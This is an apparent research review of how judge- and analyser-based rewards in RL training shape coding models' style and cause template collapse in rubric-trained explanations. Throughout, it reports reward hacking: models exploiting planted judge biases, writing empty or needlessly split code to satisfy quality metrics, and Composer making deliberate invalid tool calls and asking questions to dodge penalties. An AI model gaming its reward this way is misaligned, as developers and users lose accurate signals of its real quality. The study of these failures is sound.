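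Self-preference would pull the policy towards the judge's own habits. If many developers trained against the same few judges, their models could drift towards the same style even if no rubric included it. A panel of judges may not help much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so heavily that the panel is worth about two independent votes.

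### Does a model learn its judge's preferences?

Suppose a training judge gives 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and the "correct code" comment has the same effect on every problem. When GPT-4o judges correct Python programs, the comment raises the expected reward by 0.075. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.02$, as in the docstring example, a policy that initially wrote the comment in 1% of its programs would write it in 30% at the optimum. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the comment raises the expected reward by 0.186, and the policy would write it in 99% of its programs.

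A policy may never reach those end points, because it can learn only from programs it writes. If a habit appears in one program in a thousand, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain an example for GRPO to reinforce. If a style appears in 60% of programs, as the docstring does, nearly every group will contain some programs with it and some without.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long such learning takes. In ordinary training nobody knows exactly which preferences a judge has, so they planted one. Their system, CHERRL, computes the reward as

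$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has the planted feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, a large bonus given that an answer counted as successful once its ordinary score passed 0.5. Because the system records the two parts separately, the researchers could see when the total reward was rising without any improvement in the rubric score. The ordinary judge presumably has biases of its own, so "unbiased" means only that nobody added one.

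They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on either instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) or medical conversations (HealthBench). In each run, they planted one of four preferences: for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They counted the model as exploiting the preference once the bonus noticeably raised the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for this and took the most frequent result.

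| Planted preference | Dataset | Step at which exploitation began | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Blessings | VerInstruct | Never | |
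| Format | HealthBench | Never | |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the feature was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues argue that a model finds a preference sooner when the feature already accompanies good work, because ordinary training then reinforces both together. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the order within each dataset fits, and it also held with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0. They suspect that the model never exploited two of the preferences because the features were too rare in those kinds of answer, and that it might have found these preferences with longer training.

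Most of the features spread quickly once discovered. The exception was the format, which the model had trouble producing. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The share of answers in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, regardless of the size of the bonus.

Exploitation also lowered HealthBench scores compared with training on the ordinary judge alone, which raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus, and rose only to 44.4 with the bonus for words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessings. The shift was hard to see in single answers. Two automated monitors that examined one training step at a time missed it in three of the six runs, while an agent that compared early and late answers found it in all six.

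None of these tasks involved code, but the pattern suggests that a policy would be more likely to learn a code judge's preferences for features it already produces. It would be unlikely to produce random 24-letter names, even if the judge strongly approved of them. Docstrings, type annotations and small helper functions already appear in many good programs, so a policy would quickly discover a preference for any of them. A judge with odd preferences could therefore still push a model towards conventional code.

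Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that whether a policy can exploit a checker's error matters more than how often the error occurs. They describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of problems solved on the first try fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward, multiplied by how often the model initially used it.

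Running tests would prevent that kind of collapse in a coding model, because a wrong program would fail no matter how it was presented. But tests don't limit drift among programs that pass. The Qwen Team's model padded its web pages to score better with a judge, which shows that a policy can learn a preference about presentation in code too.

### A preference for the familiar

The biases so far concern particular features. A more general one would be a preference for whatever looks typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have such a preference, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Models trained on those ratings would then inherit it. In simpler notation than the paper's, and without its noise term, the reward for an answer $y$ is

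$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

where $U(y)$ is how useful the answer really is, $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it and $\alpha$ is now the strength of the preference for typical text. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

where $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$. When two answers are equally useful, the preference for typical text raises their odds to the power $\gamma$. Take a model with only two possible answers to the prime-number task, trial division at 70% and the sieve at 30%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and the share of trial division rises to 84%. Unlike a bonus for docstrings, this mechanism could narrow names, structure and algorithms all at once, in each case towards what the model already did most.

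Zhang and colleagues tested for the preference on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

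That is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence of how far training will narrow a model. Part of the effect could be sound judgement, because one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing may also be more probable. The units also don't match, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token (word fragment), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the reward follows the per-token average, the effect on a 100-token answer is a hundredth as strong. In the example, $\gamma$ would then be 1.01, and trial division would rise from 70% to only 70.2%.

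The random names also count against this theory. A string of 24 random letters is about as improbable as text can be, so a judge that strongly prefers typical text should have disliked it. In most of Moon and colleagues' comparisons, the judges favored the random names instead. Perhaps the preference for typical text affects ratings of helpfulness but not verdicts on correctness, or is stronger in people than in models.

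*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a reward learned perfectly from human preferences could still favour conventional answers, and that collecting more preferences would not remove the problem. But in its experiments, which trained models on example answers without a reward, some models were more varied than their target data, so not every kind of training inevitably reduces variety.

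A judge could also narrow a model's answers by scoring equally good ones differently, even if it doesn't favour familiar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions and for each of 500 pairs of answers, then compared them with the scores of reward models and judges. The scores agreed with the human ratings markedly less when people considered the answers about equally good, and when the raters disagreed with one another.

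Jiang and colleagues worry that training on such scores overvalues one good answer at the expense of others. Some of the drop in agreement is a statistical effect that any imperfect judge would show, because answers of similar quality leave less real variation for its scores to track. The worry still makes sense for any single prompt, but such arbitrary choices push a model toward one style only if they favor the same style across many prompts.

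### The comparison nobody has made

There seems to be no published experiment that gives judges two equally correct programs, one with a conventional algorithm and one with an unusual one, and checks which gets the higher quality score. In the two studies of code judges, Moon and colleagues kept each program's algorithm and changed its surface or added dead code, while Zhao and colleagues paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. HelpSteer and the open-ended questions don't test code specifically.

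A fair version of this experiment would need pairs of programs matched for efficiency and clarity as well as correctness, across many problems, with the unusual program sometimes the shorter of the two. The trial-division and sieve programs above are both nine lines long, so length bias could not explain a preference between them. But the sieve uses far more memory to check a single number, which would give a judge a good reason to prefer trial division. The experiment would also have to repeat the comparison under the rubric used in training, because a judge asked whether code is correct may well choose differently from one asked whether it is "idiomatic".

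## What happened when models were trained on code-quality rewards?

The training experiments with the clearest controls use static analysers, not judges, to score quality. Models learned to satisfy the analysers' rules, often without passing fewer tests. None of these experiments reports a measure of variety, so it is unknown whether the models' programs also became more alike in ways the rules don't cover.

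### Adding a quality score to the tests

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, made the most direct comparison. They trained three small models with GRPO on Python problems from a set of 200, once with a quality score in the reward and once without it. The score comes from a tool that combines existing analysers with some new checks. It looks for unused code, missing docstrings and type annotations, poor names, overly complex functions, insecure calls and slow operations inside loops. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to $W$, then

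$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

and the whole reward is

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{tests}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

Under this formula, the first finding reduces the reward far more than later ones. One low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, lowers a clean program's reward by 0.25, while a tenth such finding lowers it by less than 0.005. A single medium-severity finding lowers the reward by 0.36, more than the 0.30 lost by failing every test. A program with no findings that fails every test therefore scores 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding scores 0.64.

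The KL penalty is also very weak, at $\beta = 0.001$, and the method divides by the group's standard deviation. Under those settings, the docstring calculation predicts that a fully trained model would write programs with no findings wherever it could. The results on held-out problems show that the real runs did not reach that point.

| Model | Quality score without → with the quality reward | Test score without → with the quality reward |
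|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The paper concludes that correctness did not suffer, which is true of the two larger models but not of OLMo.

A better score from the analyser that supplied the reward is weak evidence of better code, so Robeyns and Aitchison also showed expert raters unlabelled pairs of programs, one from each version of Qwen, in random order, and asked which was of higher quality. The raters chose the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Some may have been responding to correctness, since that model also passed more tests. The result is still good evidence that a quality reward can produce code that people prefer. But a rater who sees two programs at a time can't tell whether the quality-trained model writes all its programs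 the same way.

One pair of solutions in the paper illustrates the change. The task is to add up the list elements at positions that are Fibonacci numbers. The model trained without the quality reward imports a module it never uses and does the addition in a loop that catches index errors. The quality-trained model does neither, adds type annotations, and begins by returning 0 if the list is empty.

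Both programs use the same algorithm but differ in surface details and structure. The early return is unnecessary because the rest of the function would return 0 for an empty list. One example can't show that a model has a habit, but a model could easily add a guard like this to every program it writes.

### How far a rewarded feature spreads

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models met a quality standard after different kinds of training. Its method, REAL, uses PPO. The reward is a weighted average of the share of tests passed and a quality score, which is 1 if an analyser finds no defects and 0 if it finds any. For general Python problems, the analyser was MyPy, which checks types and reports faults such as functions without type annotations.

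Yao and colleagues also trained models on each score alone. The table gives the percentage of 519 held-out problems on which the smallest and largest models passed every test, and the percentage on which their programs had no defects.

| Reward used in training | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: no defects | 7B: passes tests | 7B: no defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 |
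| Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 15.0 |
| Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 56.5 | 94.4 |
| Both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 66.7 | 92.3 |

For the 7B model, adding the quality score to the tests raised the share of defect-free programs from 15.0% to 92.3% and did not change the share of solved problems. When the untrained model was prompted to write maintainable code, only 23.1% of its programs were defect-free. So training can improve code quality much more than prompting can, at least when an analyser defines quality.

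These figures are also the closest thing to a controlled measurement of uniformity. Any function in a defect-free program has type annotations. Nearly all the quality-trained model's programs were defect-free, and the tests-only control rules out ordinary training as the cause. The programs converged on a surface feature that was rewarded and that many programmers would welcome. The result doesn't show whether the names, the division into functions or the algorithms converged too.

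Training on tests alone also produced a habit of writing insecure database queries, which nobody had rewarded. Yao and colleagues had models write queries for 85 held-out tasks and checked them for SQL injection, a vulnerability that lets a user's input run as part of a database command. The analyser flagged 10 of the 7B model's programs before training, 80 after training on tests alone, and none after training on both scores.

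Perhaps pasting the input straight into the query was the easiest way to pass the tests, so training made this more common in the model's programs. Whatever the reason, the result confirms that a tests-only control is needed.

Yao and colleagues also observed that the quality score levelled off earlier in training than the test score. This fits the expectation that a policy learns generic style rules quickly.

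### Rewarding quality without tests

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded only code quality, and the model learned to write empty programs, which are all identical, or programs containing only comments. Kadam cites another case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a standard composite of program length and complexity.

In the table above, training on quality alone nearly destroyed the smallest model's ability to solve problems, but the 7B model lost only 2.5 percentage points. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train four coding models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a static-checking score alone, and none collapsed. All four improved slightly on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. On the older HumanEval benchmark, three improved and one fell from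 88.4% to 85.4%.

Larger models may simply be less likely to find the empty program by chance. The runs lasted at most 719 steps, so longer training might still have led these models to produce it.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder, on combinations of scores. Adding static checking to a reward for format, syntax and tests changed its benchmark results by less than three percentage points in either direction. To measure correctness, they had each model write only its most likely program for each problem. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it can't show how much a model's solutions to the same problem vary.

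The style a reward encourages seems to depend on what does the grading. Kadam notes that rewards from analysers alone pull models towards short or empty code, whereas judges tend to favour length. The other experiments fit this. Robeyns and Aitchison's quality-trained models wrote shorter programs on average than their controls, while the Qwen Team's web pages grew longer when a judge read the source code. If two companies trained the same model, one with an analyser and the other with a judge, they might end up with recognisable but different styles.

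### Mannerisms in a commercial model

The best-known example of a quality score distorting code structure comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that models will exploit an easy route to a better reward, for example by splitting code into artificially small functions to game a complexity measure.

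For example, a function with 15 branching points has a cyclomatic complexity of 16. Splitting it into two functions, with 8 and 7 branching points, gives complexities of 9 and 8. A rule that penalizes functions above 10 no longer applies to either, although the total complexity has risen from 16 to 17 and the reader now has to follow a call between them. The same split would lower the example program's score on SlopCodeBench's measure of structural erosion from 73% to zero.

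Jackson and colleagues mention the small functions in one sentence, without giving figures or saying which model wrote them. This makes the small functions a credible illustration from people who train such models, but not a measured result. Two other tricks are described in more detail, and both concern an agent's behaviour rather than its code. The training process originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

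Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production run that used rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use. The developers watched for unwanted behaviors during training and sometimes added a reward to correct one. For example, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used the terminal for everything. The report doesn't trace either behavior to a particular reward.

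Cursor, which develops a commercial coding model, also changed the algorithm so that it doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Cursor says this division magnifies small differences between equally correct attempts, as in the docstring example.

In the report, both Composer's average score and its best score in several attempts rose during training. This is evidence against a severe loss of variety on hard problems, because extra attempts should have helped less if the model had been reduced to one approach per problem. But the scores can't rule out a narrower range of solutions, since a model that solves the prime-number task by trial division every time gets full marks on both. The report also has no run without the style rewards, so we can't tell what they contributed.

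### Do other measures agree with the analyser?

Few studies check whether a trained model's code is better by any standard except the one it was trained on. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality they weren't targeting, such as the efficiency of code from a model trained for security. Some studies graded the trained model with the same tool that supplied the reward. Yao and colleagues did this with MyPy, so their 92.3% measures how well the model learned MyPy's rules.

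The same problem arises with judges. *Orchard* (2026) trains a software agent with a rubric that gives 15% of its weight to whether a patch is minimal and addresses the root cause. The training judge's scores for this rose during the run, which shows that the policy learned to get higher scores from that judge. In the CHERRL experiments, this sometimes happened while the answers got worse.

Kadam's experiment separates the two questions. Kadam used GRPO to train two open-weight Gemma 4 models, rewarding programs that passed their tests and drew no analyser warnings. Kadam compared this with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which an untrained model writes several programs, a filter removes those that fail the public tests, and the rest are ranked by analyser warnings to choose one. Both the trained and the untrained models had four attempts per problem.

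| Measure | Model | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, best of four | Trained, best of four | Margin of error against best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 | ±2.2 |
| | 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 | ±2.1 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 31B | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 | ±0.9 |
| | 26B | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | ±0.7 |
| Judge's score out of 5 | 31B | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | ±0.11 |
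| | 26B | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 | ±0.06 |

Cognitive complexity measures how hard a function's nesting and branching are to follow. The reward used neither this metric nor the judge.

Training removed about a third of the warnings left after best-of-four sampling. Complexity hardly changed. The judge's score improved by 0.03 points for one model and 0.17 for the other, and only the second gain was larger than the margin of error. Two people rated a sample of programs and scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on average, which is within the margin of error of about 0.26. Two other training methods that used the same analysers had similar results.

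So a model can learn the style an analyser rewards without writing code that scores much better on other measures. Warnings are still a good guide to which of two ordinary programs is more readable. In a sample of 440 programs, the number of warnings had a strong rank correlation of −0.81 with Kadam's own readability ratings. But once a program has few warnings, removing the rest seems to do little for the reader.

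In another of Kadam's experiments, which involved no training, models revised their code using the analyser's findings. Warnings fell to about half the best-of-four level, but the judge gave the revised code lower scores for all four models tested.

Robeyns and Aitchison's raters clearly preferred the quality-trained code, but differences between the studies could explain the different result. Their comparison was with a model trained on tests alone, with no analyser to choose among its programs, and their models were about a tenth of the size. Their raters also had to choose between two programs, which measures how often one is better but not by how much. A small advantage, such as type annotations, could decide most of these choices and barely change a rating out of five.

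The trained models in Kadam's comparison also had four attempts and the help of the ranking, so the comparison doesn't show how much training improves a single attempt, which is what many users get.

Kadam found a similar result in a broader test, which retrained the 31B model with ten published training methods for code quality, most of which make one call per task. Seven of the ten beat a single attempt by the untrained model on every measure they targeted. Three beat the best of two such attempts, and none beat the best of about four.

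Sampling several programs and keeping the highest-ranked one can also narrow the style of solutions users see, even without training. Suppose a model writes docstrings in 60% of its programs and programs with docstrings always rank higher. The best of four programs will then have a docstring 97% of the time, because the chance that all four lack one is $0.4^4$, or 2.6%. If trial division always ranked above a sieve that the model writes 30% of the time, users would see the sieve in fewer than 1% of answers.

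Unlike training, selection leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can get the sieve back by changing the ranking. If training has stopped the model from writing sieves, getting them back may require retraining.

### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on a code-quality reward and measured how varied its programs are. Kadam's review sorts quality into maintainability, efficiency and security, with no category for variety. The review does mention a quality filter that reduced variety, but that filter was applied earlier, when selecting training data. The OpenCoder project reported that choosing files by their GitHub stars reduced diversity and made the model worse.

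Researchers already have methods for measuring variety, which they have used after other kinds of training. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) compared two training methods by sampling eight programs per problem and measuring the distance between their syntax trees, which represent the code's grammatical structure. The average distance was 0.129 with one method and 0.110 with the other. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) adds a second term to a test-based reward, as an experiment with code-quality rewards would, but this term penalizes near-duplicate programs.

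The missing experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same KL penalty and number of steps. One copy's reward would come from tests alone, and the other's from tests plus a quality score. Each task should have at least two good algorithms that the starting model already uses some of the time, since training can't suppress a method the model never used.

Each trained model would then write many programs for each new problem. Sixteen programs per problem is too few to find rare methods, because a method that a model uses in 5% of its programs would be missing from 44% of batches of 16, but from only 4% of batches of 64.

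The analysis should include only correct programs, because otherwise a model that makes many different mistakes would look creative. One of the analyses in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) does this. The analysis should also report each level of diversity separately.

| Level | What to measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | How often programs share docstrings, annotations, comment habits and naming patterns | Count features outside the quality score as well as those in it |
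| Structural | Distance between syntax trees; number and size of functions | Remove docstrings and annotations first, or a surface change will look structural |
| Algorithmic | Chance that two correct programs for the same problem use the same method | Remove comments first, since they can mislead a judge |

Researchers could identify each solution's method by adapting the judge's instructions from *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which count two answers as different only if their core methods differ, regardless of names or formatting. *DivAlgo* (2026) combines several judges with measures of code similarity, which should be more reliable than one judge.

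The last measure in the table is the probability that two of a model's programs use the same method. If the model uses trial division 70% of the time and the sieve 30% of the time, that probability is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If the sieve's share falls to 13%, as in the example where docstrings were more common in trial-division programs, the probability rises to 0.77. A quality score that affects only the surface of the code would leave it at 0.58.

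The comparison would need several runs of each kind. Huang, Xu and Li's analysis suggests that models trained on tests alone can also settle on one strategy, so both kinds of model might lose variety. Repeated runs would show whether models trained the same way settle on the same style. If the tests-only models each ended up with a different style while the quality-trained models all ended up with the same one, that would be strong evidence that the quality score determined the style, even if every model had lost the same amount of variety.

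Two more runs would make the result easier to interpret. One would omit the division by the standard deviation, to test whether this normalisation causes the narrowing. The other would reward an arbitrary feature, such as a particular comment at the top of each program, to check that the measures can detect a style known to be spreading.

A first comparison could use existing models. Robeyns and Aitchison trained three models both with and without a quality score, and Yao and colleagues did the same with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Anyone with those models could sample 64 programs per problem from each and compare the programs.

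## What happened to explanations trained on rubrics?

Researchers who train models to write explanations have seen template collapse. In the clearest case, a model trained to answer science questions came to write mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. An explanation has no tests to pass, so the judge's verdicts were the only part of the reward that protected the content.

### Headers and placeholder lists

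In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on either medical or scientific questions. Every question had its own rubric, averaging about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, the model also answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both the training judge and a stronger outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The outside judge cost 20 times as much to run, which was too expensive for grading every training answer.

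On the medical benchmark, both judges' scores for the 8B model rose at first. The outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science benchmark, the outside judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. At that point, the training judge marked 89.5% of the criteria as met, while the outside judge marked 46.0%.

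Yang and colleagues describe the answers from late in training as largely "template scaffolding", which met criteria about structure but added little content. Every late science answer hit the length limit. The outside judge found that these answers met 59.5% of the criteria requiring an example but only 41.9% of those requiring a comparison, for which a template can supply the heading but the model still has to work out the differences.

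To test whether the fixed rubric was responsible, Yang and colleagues trained other models on rubrics that kept changing. At each step they removed a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward, and scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. They still used the full rubric for evaluation. The questions, the judge and the length of training stayed the same, so these runs serve as a control. The table compares two of the 8B runs on science.

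| Measure | Fixed rubric | Half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Highest outside score | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average outside score, steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Fall from the peak by step 600 | 21.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Criteria credited by the training judge but not the outside judge, steps 400–600 | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Full-rubric reward on training questions, steps 400–600 | 94.8% | 95.7% |

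The last row rules out the explanation that dropping criteria merely slowed training. The model trained on changing rubrics scored just as well on the full rubric, and it kept its advantage with the outside judge when the researchers extended both runs to two full passes through the data.

The control runs also kept more variety, measured by entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Between steps 300 and 600, entropy on science averaged 0.295 with the fixed rubric, 0.347 with criteria dropped independently, and 0.356 with similarly worded criteria dropped together. The order was the same in medicine, but the gap was smaller.

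These differences are modest. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.295 is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 91% and 9%, and 0.347 is the entropy when the probabilities are about 89% and 11%. Entropy is also a crude measure of template collapse, which is about how similar answers are to one another. An answer that repeats the same header ten times is highly predictable even if no other answer uses that header. Yang and colleagues describe the shared layouts but don't report how similar the answers were.

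The control runs also don't rule out rubrics in general as a cause of the fall in the outside score. That score still fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so changing the rubric prevented only about a quarter of the fall. The experiment compares a fixed rubric with a changing one, but has no run trained on another kind of reward. All but one of the configurations were run only once, and all the models were small and from the same family. The outside judge's errors may also have changed as the answers grew longer.

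None of the questions asked for code. Tests would prevent a collapse this severe in code, but not in a coding model's comments, documentation or summaries of its own work.

### Why one layout pays on every question

Some rubrics prescribe a layout. Yang and colleagues reproduce one for a question about the probability that a die shows neither an odd number nor a multiple of 5. One sentence is enough to answer it, since only 2, 4 and 6 qualify, which makes the probability 1/2. One of the rubric's 16 criteria is "at least four clearly numbered sections with descriptive headings", and another is a concise explanation.

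A second rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It gives marks for a brief, direct statement of the age range, but also for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". To get full marks on either rubric, a model has to write a short report.

Most generic criteria are less specific than this, but they recur across questions. Suppose every rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, including "well organized" and "uses clear headings". A tidy layout then earns 2/30, or 0.067, on every question, while stating the right age range for nursemaid's elbow earns 0.033 on one question. Yang and colleagues' main runs went through the training questions about 1.3 times, so training covered each fact only once or twice but could reinforce the layout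 at every step.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, probably adds to this late in training, when the training judge gives credit for about 95% of the criteria and the answers to a question differ little in reward.

The reason dropping criteria helps is less obvious. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, a tidy layout and a correct fact both earn their bonuses half as often. Yang and colleagues show that, before the division, dropping criteria shrinks every answer's expected advantage by the same factor, and apart from that scaling, it changes only the noise.

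Suppose one answer beats the group average by 4 points because of a single heavily weighted criterion, and another beats it by 4 points because of four criteria worth 1 point each. When each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers are ahead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore steadier for answers that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

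This intuition is incomplete because a single layout can satisfy several criteria at once. If two criteria both reward numbered headings, dropping criteria independently removes both only a quarter of the time. The version that drops similar criteria together addresses this by removing both half the time. Its outside score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than that of independent dropping across both fields and all three model sizes. This supports the view that repeated criteria cause some of the damage, though the advantage is small.

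Developers usually have a language model write the rubrics, since training needs thousands of them, and the model can reuse its own templates, which produces repeated criteria. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, measured how often this happens. They had DeepSeek-R1 write about 2,400 criteria for 200 medical conversations using only the conversations themselves, then compared these with a similar number that it wrote after seeing similar cases and expert-written criteria as examples.

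Without examples, 1.29% of the criteria nearly duplicated one written for another conversation, compared with 0.08% when examples were included. At a looser similarity threshold, the figures were 6.38% without examples and 1.29% with them. The criterion "Uses clear and concise language" appeared word for word in the rubrics for many different conversations.

All the rates look low, and they probably understate the repetition because the measure counts shared words and pairs of words. It would miss the similarity between "well organized" and "presents the steps in a logical order", although the same layout satisfies both.

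Training on rubrics written with examples also produced a better model. It scored 17.89 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, against 10.69 for the model trained on rubrics written without examples. But the example criteria came from the rest of HealthBench, so they may have helped only because they resembled the criteria in the test.

A second comparison avoids that problem by keeping the same examples and changing the model that writes the rubrics. Rubrics from DeepSeek-R1 raised the score from 8.1 to 20.2, while rubrics from GPT-5-Chat raised it only to 12.3. Wang, Liu and colleagues think this is because GPT-5-Chat's criteria were more generic and covered fewer possible mistakes. That fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single generic list worked worse than criteria written for each question. Neither experiment measured whether generic criteria made the answers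 more alike.

### Longer answers, even with a better judge

GPT-4o-mini is a lenient judge, which may explain why placeholder lists earned such high rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared its grades with those of a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from a model that had not yet trained on the rubrics, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. Yang and colleagues took their rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, and the collapse they observed was steeper in science, where GPT-4o-mini makes more of these errors.

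Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of the two judges. At regular checkpoints, they measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The better judge therefore removed most of the cheating, and the panel's score kept pace with the training judge's.

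The answers still got worse in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of medical answers, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the better judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three judges gave both sets of verdicts, so the difference comes from the rubric and not from the judges' ability to read it.

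On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness. It lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance, 2.91 in conciseness and 1.02 in overall quality. The decline was smaller in science, but the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that depend on the answer being true or leaving something out. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

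A rubric's writer can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but can't list every irrelevant or false thing that a bad answer might add. A policy trained on such a rubric can therefore score higher by including everything that might be on the list. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. The judges that worked without a rubric were also language models, and a patient might value completeness more than they did. The study also didn't measure whether answers to different questions shared a layout. It does show that a more accurate judge doesn't remove the pressure towards long, inclusive answers, which are easy to produce from a template.

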